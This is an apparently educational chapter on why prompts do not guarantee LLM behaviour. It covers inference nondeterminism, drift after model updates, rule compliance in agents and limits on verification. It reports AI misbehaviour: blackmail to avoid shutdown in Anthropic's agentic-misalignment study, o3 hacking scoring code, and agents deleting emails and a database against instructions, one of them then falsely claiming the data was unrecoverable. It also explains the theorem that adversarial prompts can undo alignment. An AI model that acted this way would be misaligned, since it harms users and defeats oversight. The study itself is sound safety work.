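A model that runs on a shared server often gives different answers to the same prompt, even with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token and so should give the same answer every time.

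Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two fours first and then 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model's scores come from sums with thousands of terms.

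Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes differences between repeated runs of the same prompt mainly to changes in the server's workload. Servers process requests from several users in one batch, and the batch's size affects how the software divides up the sums, and so the order of the additions. A tenant's message can therefore get slightly different scores at a busy time of day, even though no text passes between users. According to the article, the main cause is not the unpredictable order in which the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish, as is commonly thought, because the usual calculations give identical results when the whole workload is the same.

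These differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another run "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and everything after that word could then differ too.

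Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. It got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Of the 1,000 runs, 992 then continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab switched to calculations that always add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. This makes a model slower, and in a separate speed test a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a free program for serving models.

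How much this affects accuracy depends on the task. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran the same tests ten times with five models, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. On some tasks, the best run was 5 to 15 points more accurate than the worst. These are some of the results for GPT-4o with a few examples in the prompt.

| Task | Median accuracy (%) | Questions with the same answer in all ten runs (%) | Questions with exactly the same text in all ten runs (%) |
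|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 100.0 | 99.6 | 36.8 |
| Public relations | 76.4 | 92.7 | 37.3 |
| Professional accounting | 74.5 | 66.7 | 4.6 |
| College mathematics | 69.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

Longer outputs varied more, probably because they contain more places where two tokens could be nearly tied. Reasoning models write especially long outputs. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On competition math problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points with a common 16-bit number format and of zero with a more precise 32-bit format.

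GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs of the model on the same 43 requirements, with several test cases requested for each. The success rate was close to 96% every time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten requirements.

The tenant prompt's output is only a few tokens long, so rounding should change the label only for messages on the border between URGENT and ROUTINE. For other messages, greedy decoding repeats a wrong label as reliably as a right one, so getting the same label ten times is not evidence that it is right.

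### When the provider updates the model

Most people who use a commercial model don't control its weights. The provider can switch to a different model under the same name, and the manager's prompt then runs on a model nobody has tested it with.

A carefully tuned prompt may lose more performance than an ordinary one when the model is replaced. If someone tried 50 versions and kept the best, that version probably did best partly because its wording and order happened to suit the old model. Experiments on order and format suggest that such advantages often don't carry over to a new model.

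*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version, while GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the 2023 researchers also asked the same version twice and found that its answers differed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. Without that comparison, ordinary variation between runs can look like the effect of an update.

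Model updates seem to be riskiest for requirements that the prompt doesn't state. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on many separate requirements. Performance got worse in 22.9% of cases, and drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt didn't mention. When the prompt didn't ask for answers that were easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to give them than the May version. An update could likewise worsen the response to the polite message about a smell of gas if the prompt has no rule about danger.

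*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that updates could raise accuracy while introducing new mistakes on individual cases, and that no single measure, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which ones. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports losses in only 2.3% of cases between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash with one prompt, but much higher rates with another prompt for nearly all the model families tested.

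*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning a version (requesting a specific dated model) and rerunning a test set after every update. Pinning only postpones the problem, because providers eventually retire old versions. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found silent failures in 14 of 180 genuine migrations. In one application, the error-handling code returned "Golden Retriever" for every photo of a dog. If the manager's software falls back on ROUTINE when the model is unavailable, a retired model could leave every emergency waiting until the next working day.

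### Reporting a prompt's performance

The sentence "The tenant prompt is 90% accurate" leaves out most of what a reader needs. A responsible report starts with the full prompt, the exact model version, the date, the decoding settings and the scoring rule. It then gives these results:

- the average score, with the number of test messages
- the lowest and highest scores across paraphrases, with the examples and their order fixed
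- the lowest and highest scores across orders, with the wording fixed
- the lowest and highest scores across repeated runs of one unchanged prompt
- the share of messages that changed label in each comparison, and which messages they were

The number of paraphrases, orders and runs belongs in the report too, because a range from 20 versions will usually be wider than one from five. The repeated runs are the baseline. If ten identical runs score between 88% and 92%, a score of 89% on a paraphrase doesn't show that the wording had an effect.

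With 300 messages and ten versions of each kind, this takes 9,000 model calls, which is affordable for short messages. Researchers who compare models have the most reason to run all of these tests. Sclar and colleagues found that changing the format could reverse which of two models scored higher, and they recommend reporting a range of scores across formats. They accept that someone building an application can reasonably choose one format that works and keep it.

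The manager could therefore skip some of the paraphrases as long as nobody edits the prompt. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) recommends checking several wordings before deployment, at least for the small models and tasks where its results were closest to the pass mark. The manager still needs to repeat runs, because they can't control the server's workload. If the manager uses these tests to pick the best version, its final score should come from messages that weren't used to pick it. How far the manager can trust that score for future messages depends on the size of the test set.

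## Prompts that set rules for a model's conduct

Suppose the property manager now has the software read the whole inbox, reply to tenants and book repairs. The software is now an agent, meaning that a language model generates requests for actions and other programs carry them out. Its system prompt now also needs rules for the agent's conduct. The agent must not tell a tenant that a plumber is coming when nobody has called one. It must refuse to give out another tenant's phone number and must get the manager's approval before booking anything.

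A wrong label affects one message, but a rule of conduct has to hold at every step of a long job, including in situations the manager never thought of, and a single failure may be impossible to undo.

### Prompts in place of alignment training

Companies now build honesty and refusals into chat models mainly through alignment training, which is further training meant to make a model behave more as people want. Researchers have also tried to get this behaviour from a prompt alone. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". Two of these researchers, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, wrote 14 fictional conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, totalling about 4,600 words, and put them before queries to base models, which have learned only to predict text. The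 largest of these models had 52 billion weights.

The team then wrote about 200 test queries, each with a better and a worse answer. A model's score for an answer *a* to a query *q* was

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)}$$

which measures how much the query raises the answer's probability. This keeps a long answer from losing just because long texts are improbable. With the conversations in the prompt, models gave the better answer the higher score more often, and the advantage grew with model size.

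The prompt also improved the scores for harmlessness, even though none of its 14 example conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. It reduced toxic language, especially in the larger models. The examples seem to have conveyed a general character that the models continued in new situations.

Askell and colleagues found it ironic that the models scored highest on honesty, because the same models made things up in open conversation. Picking the more honest of two finished answers is evidently easier than writing one. The researchers also expected prompting to have significant limits, because a model may imitate an honest-sounding speaker and still say false things about itself, such as implying that it can book a flight. The manager's agent could likewise promise a plumber when it has no way to send one.

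A 4,600-word prompt also takes up space and computation every time. Askell and colleagues therefore trained a model to behave without the prompt as the original did with it, a method they called context distillation. The training minimised

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here *p*₀ is the original model, *C* is the prompt, *X* is other text, and *p*_θ is the new model. *D*_KL measures the difference between two distributions and is zero when they match. Training directly on the prompt would have a different effect. For example, a model given the numbers 1 to 63 as a prompt will predict 64 next, but a model trained on that list won't start its next text with 64. Distillation worked about as well as the prompt on many tests, though human raters preferred the prompted model in about 53% of comparisons.

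#### Three examples instead of training

Two years later, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, argued that alignment training mostly changes a model's style. They took answers written by aligned models and checked how the matching base models ranked each token. The base version of Llama 2 7B ranked the aligned model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed most were often words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

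A small share of tokens can still greatly affect a model's conduct. Whether an answer to a harmful request begins with "sorry" or "Here" may determine the rest of the answer, so the token counts don't show that the training has only superficial effects.

Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt for base models called URIAL. The 1,011-token prompt contains a general description of a helpful and responsible assistant and three worked examples. In one example, a user asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests other ways to deal with the theft.

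GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, safety and four other qualities. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, and its official tuned version averaged 4.44. Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL, and its tuned version averaged 4.67. The smaller Llama 2 7B scored slightly lower with URIAL than its tuned version did.

The prompt had a large effect on safety. Llama 2 7B scored 1.97 with plain examples, 4.29 with URIAL, and 4.97 with a version of URIAL that had eight examples, including a second one about safety. The tuned version of the model scored 5.00. However, the 200 harmful requests came from existing collections, and nobody rewrote them to get around this prompt, as a determined user would.

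#### Where the prompt fell short

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on more models and on MT-Bench, a standard test of two-turn conversations in which a judge model scores the answers from 1 to 10. The table compares base models given the URIAL prompt with their makers' tuned versions.

| Model | URIAL, average | Tuned, average | URIAL, second turn | Tuned, second turn |
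|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.11 | 7.20 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.75 | 7.86 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.40 | 8.74 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The first two models also appeared in the original experiments, and the prompt nearly matched the training for them. For the newer or stronger models, it fell more than two points short on average. The gap was widest on the second turn, probably in part because URIAL's examples all stop after one answer. When the researchers added a second turn to the examples, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73. Adding more examples helped only up to about 10 to 30.

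Part of URIAL's apparent success came from the decoding settings. With the same settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no prompt and 7.00 with URIAL.

URIAL's prompt combines examples with written instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. Removing the instructions hardly changed Mistral's scores on MT-Bench, which suggests that nearly all of the prompt's effect came from the examples. But MT-Bench consists mainly of ordinary requests, so it can't show whether the instructions made refusals more likely.

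The examples also had to be correct. Random labels did little harm in Min and colleagues' classification experiments, but mismatched answers did much more harm in open-ended tasks. With six good examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.81 on the first turn. When Zhao and colleagues moved each answer to the next question, the score fell to 2.13.

### Adding a prohibition

Most commercial models now have alignment training before an operator adds any rules. Researchers can measure the effect of a particular rule by running the same scenario with and without the rule and counting how often the model does what the rule forbids.

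In its agentic-misalignment study of June 2025, Anthropic put 16 models in charge of email at invented companies. In one scenario, the agent read that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. The researchers then added instructions to the prompt not to endanger people and not to use personal information as leverage. Blackmail became much less common but didn't stop.

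The scenario was highly artificial: the useful secret was only a few emails away from the threat, and the researchers had closed off most of the harmless ways for the agent to pursue its goal. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a real office assistant would blackmail anyone, but they do show that a model can generate a forbidden act despite a clear prohibition.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found a similar but less dramatic result in the same month. OpenAI's o3 sometimes got high scores on programming tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring code. Telling the model to solve the task in the intended way made little difference.

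In both tests, the agent could gain something by breaking the rule. One agent could avoid a shutdown, and the other could get a better score. In ordinary work, an agent may also break a rule because the prompt contains dozens of others, or because the rule is no longer in the prompt.

### Rules from several sources

A coding agent gets its instructions from many places. The maker of the scaffold (the software that connects the model to files and tools) writes a system prompt. The project may have its own rule file, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. More instructions come from tool descriptions, notes saved from earlier sessions, and the user's request.

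In *OCTOBENCH*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from late 2025 on 217 programming tasks with instructions from all these sources. They used three scaffolds: Claude Code, Kilo and Droid. Each task had a checklist with an average of about 33 yes-or-no questions, for a total of 7,098. The questions covered the agent's actions as well as its result, because an agent can break a rule and still deliver working code. Three judge models scored the checklists. These are the averages for five of the eight models.

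| Model | Checks passed (%) | Tasks with every check passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6 | 28.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 83.9 | 18.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9 | 14.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 79.8 | 9.7 |

The figures in the right-hand column may be somewhat too low. Human auditors found that a little under 5% of the checklist items were ambiguous or otherwise flawed. At that rate, a typical task would have one or two bad items, and a single wrong mark is enough to fail the whole task.

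Telling models which rules they had broken helped, but more than half of the tasks still had at least one failure. Ding and colleagues took tasks on which the models had failed some checks, turned the failures into explicit instructions and let the models try again. Claude Opus 4.5's share of perfect tasks rose from 38.4% to 45.6%, and ChatGLM-4.6's from 21.4% to 38.2%.

The main benchmark contains no contradictions between sources. Each task in a smaller set of 32 contains one deliberate conflict and doesn't state which source should take priority. All eight models usually followed both the system prompt and the user over the project's rule file. When the system prompt conflicted with the user, neither clearly prevailed, and each model followed the system prompt in between 36% and 60% of cases.

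These percentages are rough because there were so few tasks, and some of the conflicts were over harmless matters such as emoji. Still, the manager shouldn't assume that the model will follow a rule in the system prompt over a tenant's request for an exception. The manager can at least state in the prompt which instruction takes priority.

### Small failure rates over many steps

An agent that books repairs may take hundreds of steps in a week. The arithmetic for ten rules in one prompt also applies to one rule over many steps. With 99.9% compliance at each step and independent failures, the chance of 1,000 steps without a violation is

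$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

So about 63% of such runs would contain at least one violation. For a 99% chance of a run with no violations, the agent would have to break the rule no more than about once in 100,000 steps.

Independence is a strong assumption, and without it we can infer very little from the average failure rate about how many runs will be clean. Suppose again that the agent breaks the rule in 0.1% of all steps. If every run of 1,000 steps contains exactly one violation, no run is clean. But if the agent breaks the rule at every step of one run in 1,000 and never in the others, 99.9% of runs are clean.

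If we assume that checks are independent, we can greatly underestimate how often a model passes all of them. In OctoBench, if Claude Opus 4.5 passed each of 33 checks independently with probability 0.856, it would pass all of them in about 0.6% of tasks, but it did so in 28%. Failures evidently cluster, with some tasks much easier than others and some mistakes affecting several checks at once.

When an agent's mistakes cluster in the same runs, more runs are perfect, but the bad runs are worse. An agent that has once treated a tenant's "yes please" as the manager's approval may keep doing so for the rest of the session.

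The compliance rate can also change during a run. For most of the models in OctoBench, the share of perfect tasks fell as the number of turns grew, although Claude Opus 4.5 held up well. Longer tasks may be harder, so length isn't necessarily the cause. Either way, a 99.9% rate from short tests may be too optimistic for a long job.

### Rules lost in a summary

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that she had given OpenClaw, a free personal assistant, access to her email and told it to "confirm before acting". It began rapidly deleting messages without asking. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

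Yue said the instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which a language model summarizes the conversation so far and the summary replaces the original text. Compaction is a common way to keep a long session within the model's context window. The summary apparently didn't include Yue's instruction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned this incident into an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent could list, read and delete emails. When the session passed 100,000 tokens, the software replaced it with a summary, using OpenClaw's summarising instructions. The user then sent a short message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion.

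| Stage of the session | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated by the user | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%). The rule clearly mattered, but keeping it didn't guarantee that the agent would comply.

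In 13 sessions, the agent still deleted emails even though the user had just repeated the rule. The summary may have caused this. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, it had changed a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam, so the agent had a goal that conflicted with the prohibition. The agent may also have interpreted the message to continue as permission.

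These figures come from one model, and the 100 sessions combined 20 random seeds with five messages, so they are less informative than 100 separate inboxes would be. The task is much closer to everyday use than blackmail at an invented company.

#### How often summaries drop a rule

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 standing instructions, such as a requirement to use or avoid a certain kind of action, and inserted them into long records of chats, tool use and online research. They then checked whether each instruction remained after compaction. On average, the compaction methods kept only 17% of them.

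Keeping only the last five turns lost nearly every rule given at the start. With longer records, GPT-5.4 mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of the rules, depending on the setting. When gpt-oss-120b followed OpenClaw's summarising instructions, it lost most of the rules, even though those instructions reserve a section for the user's constraints and preferences.

The rules in this test had little to do with the surrounding text, which may have made them easy to drop. So the researchers collected 126 constraints people had written in real software projects, along with records of coding agents working on those projects. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints.

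A user can make a rule a little more likely to survive summarising. On the tool-use records, putting "This is an important constraint:" in front of a rule raised retention from 9% to 22% with one set of summarising instructions and from 24% to 38% with another. Repeating the rule also helped, up to about 30 repetitions. Compacting shorter sessions kept far more rules, but this would mean compacting more often, and each summary could lose something.

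Wang and colleagues got much better results by changing the software. They had a small language model read every user message, copy any standing instruction to a separate list and attach that list to the summary. This method kept 90% to 95% of the rules. When asked to choose between an action that obeyed a rule and one that broke it, a model chose correctly about 54% of the time with the ordinary summary and 93% to 96% with the list. The list only puts the rule back in the prompt, so the model can still break it, as it can with any prompted rule.

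For the manager, the safest place for "get approval before booking" is the system prompt, provided the software resends that prompt in full after every compaction. A rule typed into the chat halfway through a session is not guaranteed to survive compaction intact.

### A deleted database

The best-known case of an agent breaking a written instruction happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He described what he wanted in ordinary language and let the agent write and run the code, a practice known as vibe coding.

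More than a week into the project, Lemkin declared a code freeze. He told the agent, partly in capital letters, to make no further changes without his permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent acknowledged the freeze and wrote that it had "panicked" when a query returned no data. That explanation is also generated text and isn't good evidence of what caused the command. The agent also wrote, falsely, that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored the database himself. Earlier in the project, the agent had filled a database with invented people despite repeated instructions not to make up data.

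Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company announced that it would automatically separate development and production databases, and that it was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing the code.

In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) attributes the deletion to what she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement, in which the operator writes a rule in the prompt and relies on the model to follow it. She contrasts this with access control, in which software would have blocked the command. In her view, the instruction was clear, and the mistake was giving the agent the power to delete the data and then asking it not to.

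One incident can't show how often such instructions fail. People rarely post about agents respecting a code freeze, and Lemkin's agent may have respected his many times before the deletion. Baracaldo's explanation for the popularity of these rules doesn't depend on the failure rate. Anyone can add a rule to a prompt in a minute, even one that no existing software could check, and the prompt will look just as complete whether or not the model follows the rule.

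## What a guarantee is and why a prompt does not supply one

The manager's forwarding program stops working if it receives anything other than a JSON object with one of the two labels. The prompt specifies this output. Suppose the model has produced it every time so far. The manager then has good reason to expect it to continue, but a guarantee is more definite than a good reason, and it has parts that the manager can look for one by one.

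### The parts of a guarantee

A formal guarantee is a proof that, under stated assumptions, a system meets a specification in every case. For the forwarding program, such a proof would need the following.

| Part | For the tenant prompt |
|---|---|
| System | One model with its exact weights, the prompt, the decoding procedure and the software that runs them |
| Specification | The output is a JSON object with one field, "label", and the value is URGENT or ROUTINE |
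| Assumptions | The provider doesn't change the model, and the hardware calculates correctly |
| Range of cases | Every message of up to 2,000 characters |
| Proof or verifier | An argument that covers every message in the range, or a program that can produce one |

A proof about one model doesn't carry over to its replacement, and a proof about messages of up to 2,000 characters doesn't cover longer messages. This specification also doesn't require the label to be right, so a model guaranteed to meet it could still label a gas leak ROUTINE.

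Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the general problem as

$$\forall x \in X, \quad \psi(f(x))$$

Here *f* is the network, *X* is the set of inputs in the range, and *ψ* is the property that every output must have. A test checks a single *x*. A verifier searches *X* for a counterexample, an input whose output lacks the property, and proves that the property holds by ruling out every possible counterexample.

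If the software samples its answers, the same message can lead to different outputs, so the specification has to cover their probabilities. For example, it could require valid outputs to have a total probability of at least 0.999. A formal guarantee can still cover this requirement, provided someone proves the bound instead of estimating the probability from a sample.

People also use the word "guarantee" for weaker things. If the model returned valid JSON for 9,990 of 10,000 past messages, that success rate describes only those messages. A statistical bound extends it to future messages, with a stated level of confidence, as long as they resemble the tested ones. The bound still allows errors and doesn't identify which messages will cause them. A vendor might also promise a refund for every invalid output. This gives the vendor a reason to be careful and settles who pays, but a refund does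 little for a tenant whose message never reached anyone.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case against guarantees from prompts has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A prompt is only an input to a fixed function.
2. Nobody has a proof of how that function behaves over all the inputs the application may meet.
3. Many requests lack an exact specification.
4. So stating a requirement in the prompt does not establish that the outputs will meet it.

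The first premise is true, because the weights stay the same whatever the prompt contains. But it doesn't show on its own that prompts give no guarantee. A Python program is also only an input to a fixed function, the interpreter, and programmers can prove things about Python programs. If a program's only output statement prints URGENT when a condition holds and ROUTINE otherwise, the program can't print "Yes, someone should come out today". Programmers can prove this because the language definition fixes what each instruction does.

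Sentences in a prompt have no such definition. Nothing in how a language model is built makes "Use one of two labels" rule out all other answers. The sentence changes how likely those answers are, and people can currently find out by how much only by running the model.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same contrast in terms of contracts. In ordinary software, a contract states what must be true before a piece of code runs and what will be true afterwards. Other parts of the program can rely on it because the code fixes the behavior. After a call to a language model, however, the required condition holds only where the surrounding program checks it. In a study of 496 such calls in 40 popular open-source agents, Weng and colleagues found that 67% of the constraints in the prompts were "prompt-only", meaning that the program stated them to the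 model but never verified them.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 tokens, so nobody can test every message. That doesn't rule out a proof, since mathematicians prove things about infinitely many numbers without trying each one. But such proofs require known structure, and researchers understand very little of the structure in a large model's billions of weights. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes the black-box nature of these models as a fundamental challenge for certification.

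This premise is about what people know now, so it could become false. Someone may eventually prove that a particular model with the tenant prompt returns valid JSON for every message. The guarantee would then come from the proof, which would have to account for the model's weights. The proof would not cover the same prompt with a different model.

The third premise applies to only some requirements. The request for JSON has an exact specification because JSON has an exact grammar. "Decide whether a tenant's message needs someone to act today" has no exact specification, since two careful managers could disagree about a dripping tap. Without one, there is no definite claim to prove, even about a model that researchers fully understand.

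The tenant prompt may still produce valid JSON for every message anyone ever sends, but nobody can know that it will.

### Does every output have some probability?

The softmax function gives even a forbidden answer some probability. People often jump from this to a stronger conclusion, that the model must eventually break any rule that can be broken.

For plain sampling, the mathematics is correct, but the probability may be too small to matter. If a forbidden answer has eight tokens, each with a probability of one in a million, the whole answer has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁸. A system that had produced a billion answers a second since the Big Bang would have produced about 4 × 10²⁶ answers, almost certainly without producing that one. The total probability of all forbidden answers may be much larger, but the shortcut doesn't estimate it. Computers also round very small numbers, so in ordinary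 32-bit arithmetic, a token whose score is more than about 104 below the highest score gets a probability of exactly zero.

The shortcut fails completely when software discards unlikely tokens. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMChecker, a tool that relies on discarding them. At each step, it keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 0.9, or until it has kept a maximum number. For the Gemma model, three tokens were enough on average to reach 0.9. The tool builds a tree of all the texts that these tokens can form after one given opening, up to a fixed length. A model checker, a program that analyzes every path through such a tree, then calculates the exact probability of reaching a text with some property, such as containing a biased word.

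That probability can be zero. If the application also samples only from the kept tokens, the biased word is impossible after that opening. If the application samples from the full distribution, the zero applies only to the part of the distribution that the tree covers. With a threshold of 0.9, up to a tenth of the probability can fall outside the tree at each step, so after ten tokens the tree might cover only about 35% of the distribution (0.9¹⁰).

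With greedy decoding and exactly reproducible calculations, each prompt has only one possible output. The model may then follow a rule for every message in the range, but the manager still has no proof that it does, because none of the argument's premises depends on random sampling.

A formal guarantee is compatible with a small chance of failure if the failure falls outside the guarantee's assumptions or the specification allows for it. For example, a stray particle can change a bit in a computer's memory, so engineers who give guarantees for ordinary software state the assumption that the hardware works.

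### Three hard cases

#### A million uses without a failure

If the tenant prompt has sorted a million messages without a known mistake, the manager should first find out who checked them. Invalid JSON would have stopped the forwarding program, but a wrong ROUTINE label could have gone unnoticed.

If someone did check the labels, the record is excellent evidence, and the manager would be sensible to rely on it for similar messages, but it isn't a proof. If one message in ten million is of a type that always gets the wrong label, there is about a 90% chance that none of the first million messages was of that type. The manager may reasonably decide that this risk is too small to worry about, as people do with most things they rely on.

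#### A short list of possible inputs

Now suppose the manager replaces the free-text message with a form. Tenants choose one of 12 problems, one of five places in the building and one of four times of day, which makes 240 combinations. The manager runs all 240 and checks that each output is correct.

If the decoding is exactly reproducible, this does certify the system for as long as the weights, the prompt and the software stay the same. Greedy decoding alone does not make it reproducible, so the manager would also need calculations that don't depend on the server's workload, like those Thinking Machines Lab used.

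So a system that includes a prompt can have a guarantee, but the proof consists of the 240 results. However well the prompt is written, there is no proof until someone has run every case, and the proof would hold even if the prompt were nonsense that happened to produce the right labels. Once the 240 correct answers are on file, the manager could also look them up in a table and stop using the model. If the form has even one free-text box, there are again too many possible cases to run.

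#### "Be polite"

The manager's agent also writes replies to tenants, and its prompt includes an instruction to be polite. Politeness has no exact specification, so the manager might substitute something that does, such as a list of banned words. It would be possible in principle to prove that the agent never uses those words. But a rude reply, such as "As your lease makes clear, your ceiling is not our concern", would probably contain none of them.

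Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, face this problem with harmful text and insecure code. They accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and that no program can decide for every piece of code whether it is secure. They therefore choose a program that returns a definite result for each output, such as a classifier that scores toxicity, and make all their guarantees relative to it. Such a guarantee is only as useful as the checking program. If the classifier misses cold, dismissive replies, the guarantee does not cover them.

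### Behavior Expectation Bounds

The argument so far shows only that nobody has proved that a prompt works in every case. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) tried to prove the stronger claim that for some behaviors no standing prompt can work in every case.

Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, starts with one kind of behavior, such as politeness, and gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's score is the average over the sentences it might generate. The model's distribution over text, *P*, is a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

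$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

The main theorem has three assumptions:

- The weight of the bad part, *α*, is above zero, however small.
- The bad part has an average score of at most *γ*, a negative number, whatever prompt comes first.
- The two parts remain distinguishable. In text from the bad part, the average logarithm of how much more probable each new sentence is under the bad part than under the good part stays above a positive number *β*, however long the text gets.

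Then for any small positive number *ε*, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below *γ* + *ε*, with a length in sentences of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The reasoning resembles the Bayesian calculation for the danger rule and the tone rule. Each sentence in the prompt can multiply the odds of the bad part by about *e*^β, so a finite number of sentences can overcome any starting odds. Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for log(1/*α*) and 5 to 20 for *β*, based on experiments with Llama models. With log(1/*α*) = 20, *β* = 10 and *ε* = 0.1, the formula gives about 2.4, so three sentences would be enough even though the bad part starts with a weight of only two in a billion.

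A second theorem covers standing instructions like those in a system prompt. Under further assumptions, including that the instructions are typical text from the good part, they lengthen the required prompt roughly in proportion to their own length but don't make it impossible. In an experiment with Llama 2 13B, the default system prompt delayed the change in behavior by about one sentence. Generating *n* answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only log(*n*)/*β* sentences, which is less than half a sentence for 100 answers if *β* is 10. According to Wolf and colleagues, greedy decoding and discarding unlikely tokens don't prevent the effect either, because the whole distribution moves towards the bad part.

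Some people deliberately look for inputs that make a model break its rules, and the model's good behavior on ordinary messages is weak evidence of how it will respond to those inputs.

#### Objections to the assumptions

The mixture assumption is easy to accept, because any distribution can be divided into two parts. The other assumptions are more demanding. The bad part must behave badly after every possible prompt, including long and friendly ones. Nobody can inspect the bad part to check this, because a trained network doesn't come with its parts separated. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their experiments they used a second model, trained to show the unwanted behavior, as a stand-in for the bad part. Their values for *α* and *β* may therefore be far from the values for the model's real parts, if it has any.

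The two parts might also become harder to tell apart as a text gets longer. Wolf and colleagues show that it is enough to assume the difference shrinks gradually, though the required length may then follow a different formula. They also assume that every sentence has a true score, which is doubtful for something as ambiguous as politeness. Their theorems cover only the next sentence the model generates.

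A further objection is that the prompt has to fit within the model's context window or the application's length limit. Wolf and colleagues accept that a length limit could protect a model in theory. But if three sentences are enough, almost any useful application would allow a prompt that long.

Wolf and colleagues conclude that an adversarial prompt can undo any realistic alignment process that leaves the model's weights fixed during use. This conclusion is broader than their theorems, which apply only to models that meet the assumptions. The theorems also don't show how often a model will misbehave with ordinary tenants. The four-step argument against guarantees from prompts would hold even if every real model violated the assumptions.

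### What verifiers can prove about a network

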